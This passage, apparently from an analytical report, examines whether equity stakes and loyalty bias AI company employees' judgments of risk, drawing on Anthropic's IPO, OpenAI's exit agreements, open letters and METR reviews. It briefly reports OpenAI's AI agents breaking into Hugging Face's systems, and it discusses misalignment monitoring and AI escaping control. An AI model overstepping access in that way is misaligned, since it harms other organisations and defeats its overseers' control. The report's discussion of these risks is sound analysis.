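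A survey that measures only how much stock employees have received would mix these two effects, which could cancel out. Researchers would need to record separately the shares an employee still holds and the money she has made by selling others. This distinction matters for Anthropic and other AI companies whose staff own a lot of stock. Money from past sales still might not make her independent, because someone who believes that favors should be repaid may feel deeply indebted to the company that made her rich.

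How soon employees can sell also matters. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, 211 participants imagined holding options that would vest (become theirs to use) soon or much later, and that were profitable or unprofitable at the current share price. When vesting was near, people with profitable options were more willing to report fraud than people with unprofitable ones. If a stake simply silenced people, those with profitable options should have been among the least willing.

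Scheetz and colleagues offer two explanations. These employees may want to stop the fraud before it does more damage to the company, or they may plan to sell first and report afterwards. Half of the participants who held stock options said they would sell their stock if they discovered fraud and had the chance. Selling would let them cash out before the fraud became public, but it is illegal insider trading. An employee who learns of the fraud and obeys the law may therefore have to keep her shares until it becomes public.

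## How much equity do AI company employees hold, and on what terms?

The financial stakes in studies of fraud and biased judgment were tiny compared with those at some AI companies. In the earlier calculation from Call and colleagues' figures, a year's grant gave the average employee options on $12,200 of shares. At Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, the average employee held equity worth about $44 million when the company listed its shares on November 19, 2026. We therefore have to extrapolate far beyond these studies to say how such a stake affects judgment.

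### Anthropic's equity

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports, from the company's registration statement, that staff held about 1.8 billion options and over 1.1 billion other awards. The options let holders buy shares at an average price of $2.91. The company offered its shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day.

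| | Number | Value of each at $83 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 1.8 billion | $80.09 | $144 billion |
| Other awards | 1.1 billion | $83.00 | $91 billion |
| Both | 2.9 billion | | $235 billion |

Divided among 5,300 employees, $235 billion averages about $44 million each, or $52 million at the first day's closing price. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*, reached nearly the same figures, $232 billion in total and $44 million each.

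The true average could be lower, because former employees may hold some of these awards. If they held 15 percent, for example, the average for current staff would be $38 million. The total probably includes unvested awards, which employees usually lose if they leave. Taxes could also take about half of what a high earner in California receives. But the total may omit shares that staff already own outright, which might be one reason the headline of *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) puts the staff's gain at $430 billion.

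The average is also a poor measure of what a typical employee holds. Cameron cites outside estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. If all 2,800 still work there, the median employee has slightly more than $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. Both figures can be right if, for example, the 2,500 people with less than $10 million average $4 million and the 2,200 with between $10 million and $100 million average $30 million. The top 600 would then hold about $159 billion, or two thirds of the total.

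A 10 percent fall from the offer price would take $8.30 off each share and cost the average holder about $4.5 million. The share price fell by a similar amount on the second day of trading, from $97.17 to $88.91. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $1 million in a 10 percent fall, still more than most engineers earn in a year.

Most of these options behave almost like shares because their exercise price is so low. A recent hire's options could fall by a much larger percentage than the shares do. At an exercise price of $60, each option would be worth $23 at the offer price and $14.70 after a 10 percent fall in the share price, a loss of 36 percent. The recent hire could have far less money at stake than a colleague who joined in 2022 and still have more reason to worry about bad news.

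Employees also have some formal power over the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), staff other than the founders receive a special class of stock that carries votes on limited matters but no right to any money. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to be "financially disinterested". The founders and employees do have billions at stake, and according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, they can together overrule the trust.

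### When staff can sell

According to Fore, Anthropic staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day, and can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that most holders can sell the rest within 180 days of the November 18 prospectus, or sooner if first-quarter results trigger an earlier release. The table applies these terms to two holders at the offer price, before tax and assuming all their holdings have vested.

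| When | Share of holding released | Average holder ($44 million) | Holder with $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trading day | 10% | $4.4 million | $1 million |
| After 2026 results | 35% | $15.5 million | $3.5 million |
| By mid-May 2027 | 55% | $24 million | $5.5 million |

Even someone who sells as much as she can will therefore keep more than half of her original holding until the spring of 2027. The founders may have to wait up to a year.

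Nobody outside the company knows how much stock staff have sold. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) notes that up to 315 million shares became available on the first day, but that figure also includes shares held by former employees, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers. If it is a tenth of the whole group's holdings, the group held about 3.15 billion shares, reasonably close to the 2.9 billion options and awards.

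Selling even the first 10 percent of their shares matters for employees' independence. An engineer with $10 million in stock who sold $1 million and kept half after tax might be able to afford to lose her job, though her other $9 million would still depend on the share price. After the restrictions on selling end, keeping the shares becomes more of a choice, and the remaining large holders may be the people who already trusted the company most.

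### Shares promised to charity

Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity. Pollard (2026) valued these pledges at $112 billion in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Canelakes reports that the company calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its registration statement. Each founder's stake was worth about $19.9 billion at the offer price, so a founder who honors the pledge will still keep about $4 billion.

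About half of the staff take part in a separate donation program. Anthropic adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which Anthropic would match with $53 billion in shares. The pledged stock equals roughly 9 percent of the value of the staff's options and awards, so staff keep most of their personal stake.

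An employee who plans to give away her shares may still care a lot about their price because of what the money will do. Suppose she has pledged $5 million of stock to a malaria charity, with a three-to-one match. The charity would get $20 million, and a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost it $2 million. If the charity can save a life for about $5,000, which is near some estimates for the best programs, she might think of that fall as 400 deaths. She would then have a moral reason to hope that a worrying safety test was wrong, and moral justification is one of the most respectable ways to excuse an employer.

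A pledge to donate shares can replace an employee's selfish motive with an altruistic one without making her more objective. It probably reduces some kinds of pressure, since a fall in the price of pledged stock doesn't threaten her house or retirement. An employee who donates because she cares about strangers may also take the harm AI could do to them more seriously. No study seems to have compared the judgments of employees who pledged their shares with those of employees who kept them.

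### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI used to pay its staff partly in profit participation units, which gave them a share of future profits up to a limit. In October 2025 it reorganized its business as a company with ordinary stock. That month, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a $500 billion valuation. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that the company's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. This is a yearly amount, so it isn't directly comparable with the average of $44 million that Anthropic's staff had accumulated.

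Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges or permits a sale, so the company controls who may sell, how much and when. An employee with $10 million of private stock may reasonably worry that a hostile manager could exclude her from the next sale.

Google and Meta employees typically receive restricted stock units, which turn into shares as they vest over several years. Because both companies are publicly traded, staff can sell those shares almost immediately, except when company rules forbid trading around earnings reports. An employee who always sells her shares as they vest mostly has only her unvested stock at risk. Google's share price also depends on advertising and cloud computing, so a safety problem in one AI model should affect an AI researcher's wealth less at Google than at Anthropic or OpenAI.

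Some employees at established companies also have far more money at stake than their typical colleague, so not everyone there is financially independent of the company. Meta reported median total pay of about $417,000 for 2024, but according to the New York Times it offered one 24-year-old AI researcher about $250 million over four years in 2025.

### OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements

Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, or if they signed and then broke it. Kelsey Piper, who reported these terms in Vox in May 2024, wrote that the agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, refused to sign even though he believed this would cost him about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

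Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Piper then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers to take back vested equity. The documents also allowed OpenAI to exclude former employees from share sales, which could have made their equity nearly worthless in practice.

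Later that month, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested units. It released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to criticize each other, and removed those terms from its standard exit papers. In June it said former employees could take part in share sales on the same terms as current staff.

OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but the threat alone could have silenced people. The agreements could have changed what former employees said without changing what they believed, so the lack of public criticism from people who left before May 2024 is rather weak evidence that they approved of the company. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

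### Which whistleblower laws apply

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. They can report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage through a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

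This protection covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company, not to journalists. It may not cover an engineer who finds a danger by accident if managing such risks isn't part of her job. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it requires them to reasonably believe that someone has broken a law or regulation, so it doesn't protect those who report something they consider dangerous but legal.

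The main federal protections concern fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected securities fraud, and Anthropic's listing clearly brought its staff under that rule. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, someone whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The Securities and Exchange Commission also forbids agreements that stop people from reporting possible violations to it. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of using such agreements.

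An employee worried about a dangerous model would have to show how the danger relates to investors. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so a report that AI is dangerous in general would add little. Evidence that the company had misstated a particular test result could matter a great deal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to cover AI dangers more directly, but Congress did not pass it that year.

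Laws against retaliation also don't cover the money an employee loses on her equity if her report lowers the share price. A Dodd-Frank award might make up for this loss, but Senate Bill 53 offers no reward.

### Hiring people who believe in the mission

Anthropic seems to look for recruits who care about its mission and not just its shares. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that an interviewer asked one applicant how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Other applicants remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. Interviewers choose from suggested questions, so candidates may get different ones.

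Truthful answers to this interview question could help Anthropic choose people who are less influenced by money. But applicants can guess which answer the interviewer wants, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. One person wrote on an anonymous workplace site that they told the interviewer they would be unhappy if the stock became worthless, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like this. The question may exclude some candid applicants as well as some greedy ones.

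Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices made them choose it. He hopes rivals will copy those practices, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. Listing reasons why their new employer is more responsible than its competitors could also make new hires believe those reasons more firmly. This is speculation, but it fits the suggestion by Moore and colleagues that people can persuade themselves by arguing for a side.

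None of this shows that Anthropic's employees identify unusually strongly with the company, since nobody has published their scores on an identification scale. Nolan reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. These employees may identify more with the cause than with the company. Like an auditor's profession, the cause could give them a standard for criticizing their employer. It could also make criticism harder if they think the cause depends on Anthropic's success.

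The interview question doesn't distinguish these two attitudes very well. It is about how a candidate would feel if Anthropic's leaders sacrificed the share price for safety, and a loyal employee and an independent-minded one could both honestly say they would support that. The two would be more likely to differ if the leaders decided to carry on and the employees thought they should stop.

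## Do AI company employees play down their own company's risks?

Many employees of AI companies say publicly that AI could cause human extinction, so as a group they don't seem to deny that the technology is dangerous. It is much harder to tell whether they judge their own employer too favorably, because most of the public evidence covers only their fear of AI. An engineer can fear AI and still believe that her company is the most likely to handle it safely.

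### The technology, the industry and the company

A researcher could ask an AI company employee how dangerous AI is, whether AI companies in general behave responsibly, and whether her own company is safer than its rivals. If identifying with her company distorts her answers, it should distort the last one most, because an unfavorable comparison with rivals threatens her identity most directly.

A warning about the technology may not threaten an AI company employee's self-image. Huamani (2026), in *Gambling with our lives*, notes that Anthropic has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading AI companies. If AI is extremely dangerous, it matters more that careful people build it, and an Anthropic employee can count herself among them. Criticism of the industry is less comfortable, but she can make an exception for her own employer unless the critic says it is no safer than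 the others. Her shares may also give her a reason to want her employer to be seen as safer, since customers and regulators may favor the company they trust most.

A survey question about AI risk in general can fail to detect this bias. Suppose one employee puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if her company builds the most advanced AI first and 20 percent if a rival does. If she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, her overall estimate is 15 percent. A colleague who puts the chance at 15 percent whichever company wins would give the same answer to the survey, but only the first employee has a safety reason to help her company win.

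### What employees have said

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need in order to control how fast automated AI research advances. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. By September, the statement had more than 1,300 signers.

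The signers were asking for the ability to slow down later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that they didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. Nolan also quotes a policy expert who had talked to many signers and said they didn't want a pause. But some wanted more than the statement requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

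In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were racing to be first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

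Two people still at Anthropic then publicly confirmed some of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work (research on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said he was speaking only for himself.

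Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team, describes many former colleagues as "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building" in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He also pointed out that Hubinger had worked on these problems since long before there was money in them.

Simple denial can't explain any of this. If worries about the share price kept staff from mentioning danger, staff should have been especially quiet in September, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But general warnings may have done the company little harm, since it had itself told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Huamani notes that skeptics even see such warnings as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his fears were a marketing stunt, and his resignation makes that motive seem unlikely.

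### What the warnings leave open

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were self-selected, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about the average employee. There is no official count of how many people could have signed. The best available figures come from Andrew Trask, who compared the first evening's signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

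| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn counts include sales and office staff, the Google figure seems to cover only its AI laboratory DeepMind, and Meta is missing. If a third of Anthropic's employees were researchers and engineers, and all its signers came from that third, 29 percent of that group would have signed. We also can't assume that everyone who didn't sign disagreed. Some people probably never saw the statement or disliked its wording, and others may have worried about their careers. Many may also have no strong opinion about where AI is going, because they see their work as just a job.

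Signing the statement didn't require anyone to oppose their employer. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with her chief executive and several founders, as we would expect of a loyal employee as well as a worried one. Anthropic's high share of signers may therefore reflect loyalty, the kind of people it hires, or both. The Google signers are slightly better evidence of independence, since the news reports mention no endorsement from Google.

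The statement is also easy for a loyal employee to accept because it blames competitive pressure for the difficulty of slowing down and doesn't criticize any company. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, complained that it still played down the danger. He objected, for example, to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought made AI sound like a good thing that needs a bit of extra care. Mowshowitz thinks the statement was deliberately vague because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. If that is right, many signers are more worried than the statement suggests, but we still don't know how they compare their own company with others.

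The posts by Hubinger and Marks are more informative, but they too are mostly about the technology. In the passages Nolan quotes, both confirm that AI could kill everyone and that nobody can reliably align it, but neither repeats Coxon's charge that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly. Marks wrote about "AI developers" in general and said companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

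Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is the hardest of these statements to reconcile with defensiveness, because it is specifically about his own employer and the work he leads. But it doesn't compare Anthropic with other companies, and he may think they are even further from having a plan.

An employee can also be alarmed about future AI and fairly relaxed about the models her company sells now. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low risk of contributing to a catastrophe through actions of their own. Hubinger was one of the report's two internal reviewers. Its conclusion doesn't contradict a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, because the decade includes models that don't exist yet. So a frightening forecast isn't evidence that an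 employee judges current products harshly.

Benton made one of the few direct comparisons between companies. He wrote that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the break-in by OpenAI's AI agents into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, but that this was "partly a matter of luck". An employee who wanted to think well of Anthropic would more naturally have said that it was more careful. But Benton had already left the company, so his remark shows only what a former employee was willing to say.

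### When employees side against their employer

Employees' loyalty is easier to distinguish from their judgment when the two would lead them to act differently. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their employers to resist the Pentagon's pressure. They were supporting limits set by a competitor, even though their own companies stood to lose a contract.

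An employee who simply favored her own company would not have signed the letter. But one who identified with her company might have signed because she wanted it to be the kind that refuses such work, as the normative conflict model predicts. Google staff had some reason to see their employer as that kind of company. After thousands of them protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage, Google let the contract expire and published ethical principles for AI. The letter also concerned how customers use AI rather than whether a company's models are safe, and its nearly one thousand signers were a small fraction of the combined workforce.

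#### Political donations

Federal filings list large political donors by name and employer. The San Francisco news site Mission Local compared donations by AI company staff and executives from January 2025 to June 2026. Many of the donations concerned Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who supported AI safety rules.

| | Executive | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards | Five gave $2.2 million to Public First, and 45 gave $254,000 to Bores |
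| OpenAI | President Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million to two political networks, one of which spent $6 million against Bores | Two gave $205,000 to a group that supported Bores, and 16 gave $86,000 to Bores |

The OpenAI donors gave to Bores, a candidate their company's president was trying to defeat. This is fairly good evidence that they could make political judgments independently of him. The Anthropic donors may have been just as independent, but we can't tell, because they and Amodei supported the same side. The average gift to Bores was about $5,600 among Anthropic donors and $5,400 among OpenAI donors.

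Very few employees donated. The 16 OpenAI employees who gave to Bores were about 0.15 percent of its staff on LinkedIn, and the 45 at Anthropic were about 0.8 percent. At Google DeepMind, one engineer gave $250,000 of the roughly $320,000 that staff contributed to federal races. Zhao Li, a political scientist interviewed by Mission Local, described the donors as a subset of workers with strong opinions, money to give and presumably secure jobs. An employee can also favor regulation because she distrusts other companies, so a donation doesn't show she is worried about her own.

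#### The 2023 letter at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had taken part in the firing, also signed the letter. Altman returned within five days.

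Over 90 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter, compared with about 3 percent of its much larger staff on the first day of *Pacing the Frontier*. The 2023 letter is weak evidence that money or loyalty overrode concern about safety, though people often cite it as proof. Altman's firing endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, so staff had a strong financial motive to sign. Many also admired Altman and didn't want to lose their colleagues or see the company collapse. And the board had barely explained its decision, so even an employee with no shares and no particular loyalty might have thought it had behaved badly. Since each of these was a reason to sign, we can't tell from the letter which ones mattered.

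The letter is better evidence of how much power AI employees have when nearly all of them act together.

### How outside evaluators judged Anthropic's risks

Researchers could also look for bias by comparing what insiders and outsiders conclude about the same models. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, the company's staff rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) as low. They had rated it "very low" in the previous edition, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had earlier missed, in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

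In October, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

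Outsiders rated the risk no higher than Anthropic's staff did, which suggests that the staff weren't simply in denial. The two groups disagreed about how good the evidence was and how much the company's own work had contributed to safety, and loyalty might affect both judgments. An employee who identifies with Anthropic would like to think that its models are safe because her colleagues trained and monitored them well. She would probably find it less satisfying if they were safe because they weren't powerful enough to do much harm. The difference matters in practice because limited ability will stop protecting anyone as models improve.

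There are more innocent explanations. Anthropic's staff know their safeguards in detail, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of the company's document, so the staff may have had good reasons for confidence that they explained badly. A published assessment is also a corporate document, written for regulators, customers and scientists, and may not match what its writers privately believe. The writers did list ways they could be wrong, for example that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than they thought.

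METR's reviews of a different risk, that AI would speed up research too much, including research on AI itself, had similar results. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 assessment, the reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but considered the evidence inadequate. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), they agreed that the risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself.

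METR isn't a perfectly neutral standard. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers said they changed none of their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company shared far more information but then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. Evaluators and company researchers also belong to the same small professional community, and those with the same training and friends may have some of the same blind spots. Benton, for example, left Anthropic to join METR.

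We also can't say whether Anthropic's staff or METR's reviewers came closer to the true risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Researchers can compare nuclear plant employees' ratings with later shutdowns, but the fact that an AI catastrophe hasn't happened is compatible with a risk of either 0.1 percent or 10 percent.

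### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey could avoid some of the problems with open letters by inviting people regardless of their views. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from 4,260 people who had recently published AI research. About 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public in an earlier survey. When asked for their single biggest worry, only about 3 percent mentioned existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or future.

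O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely than other researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which resembles the affiliation bias among toxicologists. However, company and university researchers gave similar answers to most of the other questions compared. For example, 43 percent of company researchers and 47 percent of university researchers said that companies should train AI only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. That rule would have been expensive for companies, so a strong bias toward employers should have produced a larger gap.

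Company researchers were also somewhat more likely than others to name hype (7 percent against 4 percent) or jobs (9 percent against 7 percent) as their main worry. The difference on hype was statistically significant, but O'Donovan and colleagues give no significance level for the difference on jobs. It could easily be due to chance, since fewer than 1,000 respondents worked outside universities and research organizations. About 2 percent of the others named environmental damage, but no company researchers did. Only this last difference looks much like employees protecting their employer, and it involves very few people.

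These results can't show how employees judge their own company. The survey compares companies as a group with universities, so an OpenAI researcher and someone who builds recommendation software for a retailer could both count as industry. Fewer than 8 percent of the people invited took part, and they answered in mid-2024. AI has improved a lot since then, and many people have probably changed their minds.

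A 2022 survey provides a rough comparison for Hubinger's estimate. Nolan reports that the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, or 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's figure of over 10 percent is at least as high, and it covers only the next decade. He isn't playing down the danger of AI relative to his field, though someone who chose to lead alignment research was probably more worried than most to begin with.

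None of these surveys measured how strongly respondents identified with their employer or how much of its stock they held. No published study appears to measure identification, stock ownership and risk judgment together in AI company staff, so the size of any bias is unknown.

Researchers could get a first estimate without measuring identification if they asked employees of several companies to rate the safety of every company, including their own. The table shows invented average ratings from 1 to 10.

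| | Rating of company A | Rating of company B | Rating of company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of A | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Staff of B | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Staff of C | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose Company A's staff give it 8 for safety, while everyone else gives it 6. The staff of B and C also rate their own companies 2 points higher than outsiders do. Everyone rates C as less safe than A except C's own staff, who rate the two equally. Real results would be harder to interpret, because employees know more about their own company and tend to join companies they already admire. But if the staff of each company thought their own was the safest, most of them would have to be wrong. Adding a short identification scale and a question about shares would show whether the extra points came mainly from loyal employees, from those with the most money at stake, or from both.

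### Can responsible people make up an irresponsible company?

Even if AI employees judge the dangers honestly, their companies may act recklessly, partly because each person controls very little. If ten teams each make a decision that adds a 1 percent chance of a serious accident, and each thinks the benefit is worth it, the chance of at least one accident is nearly 10 percent. People who object may also leave, and their replacements will probably object less. A company that cares only about money has no more to lose from destroying the world than from going bankrupt, so its financial incentives don't correct this recklessness.

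Competition is the reason employees themselves mention most. According to Benton, many safety researchers feel that they may take part in enormous harm if their company continues, but that less conscientious people will take its place if it stops. Suppose an employee wants only to prevent a catastrophe and estimates its probability as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
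|---|---|---|
| Her company slows down | 5% | 20% |
| Her company races | 8% | 15% |

If the rival slows down, she wants her company to slow down too, because the risk would be 5 percent instead of 8. If the rival races, she wants her company to race, because she thinks letting the rival lead would raise the risk from 15 to 20 percent. Employees of the rival might have the same beliefs with the companies reversed. Both companies would then race and everyone would face a 15 percent risk, although everyone would prefer 5 percent. These employees could sincerely sign *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks for a way to slow down together, and still keep working on the next model.

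This reasoning depends heavily on how she compares her company with its rival. She thinks the risk is 8 percent if her own company races alone but 20 percent if the rival does. If she thought the two were equally careful, she would put both at 8 percent and want her company to slow down whatever the rival did. She supports racing only if she believes the risk from the rival racing alone is above 15 percent. If an unbiased estimate were 14 percent and loyalty added 2 points, she would support racing when she otherwise wouldn't. If employees at each company think the other company is more dangerous, at least one group must be wrong, even though all of them might be completely honest about how dangerous AI is.

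In October 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's approach in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin had listed nine actions that seemed inconsistent with the company's warnings. They included spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, dropping commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe, and commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered that Anthropic has always pursued a "race to the top", raising industry standards by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He argued that this works much better if the company is among the leaders.

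He also listed safety measures that had lost the company money or influence, such as supporting California's Senate Bill 53, adding strong safeguards against biological weapons and refusing the Pentagon's terms. He conceded that some of the actions on Calvin's list were mistakes. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, but thinks that other considerations had compelled the company to act in several cases. He also argues that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

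These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about more than profit. They are weaker evidence that staying at the frontier makes the world safer. Whether it does depends on what rivals would do if Anthropic slowed down. Employees have to guess how rivals would respond, and those who identify with the company have a reason to expect competitors to behave badly.

Another reply is that employees are less trapped than they feel. Li argues that people with such scarce skills have considerable power, and OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back in only five days. If 90 percent of the researchers at a leading company refused to train a model until it met a safety standard, managers would find it very hard to replace them. But even a very worried employee might not join them if she believed that a rival would then take the lead. Coxon therefore urged researchers at every company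 to use the moment to "call for different conditions", so that nobody would have to trust a competitor to stop first.
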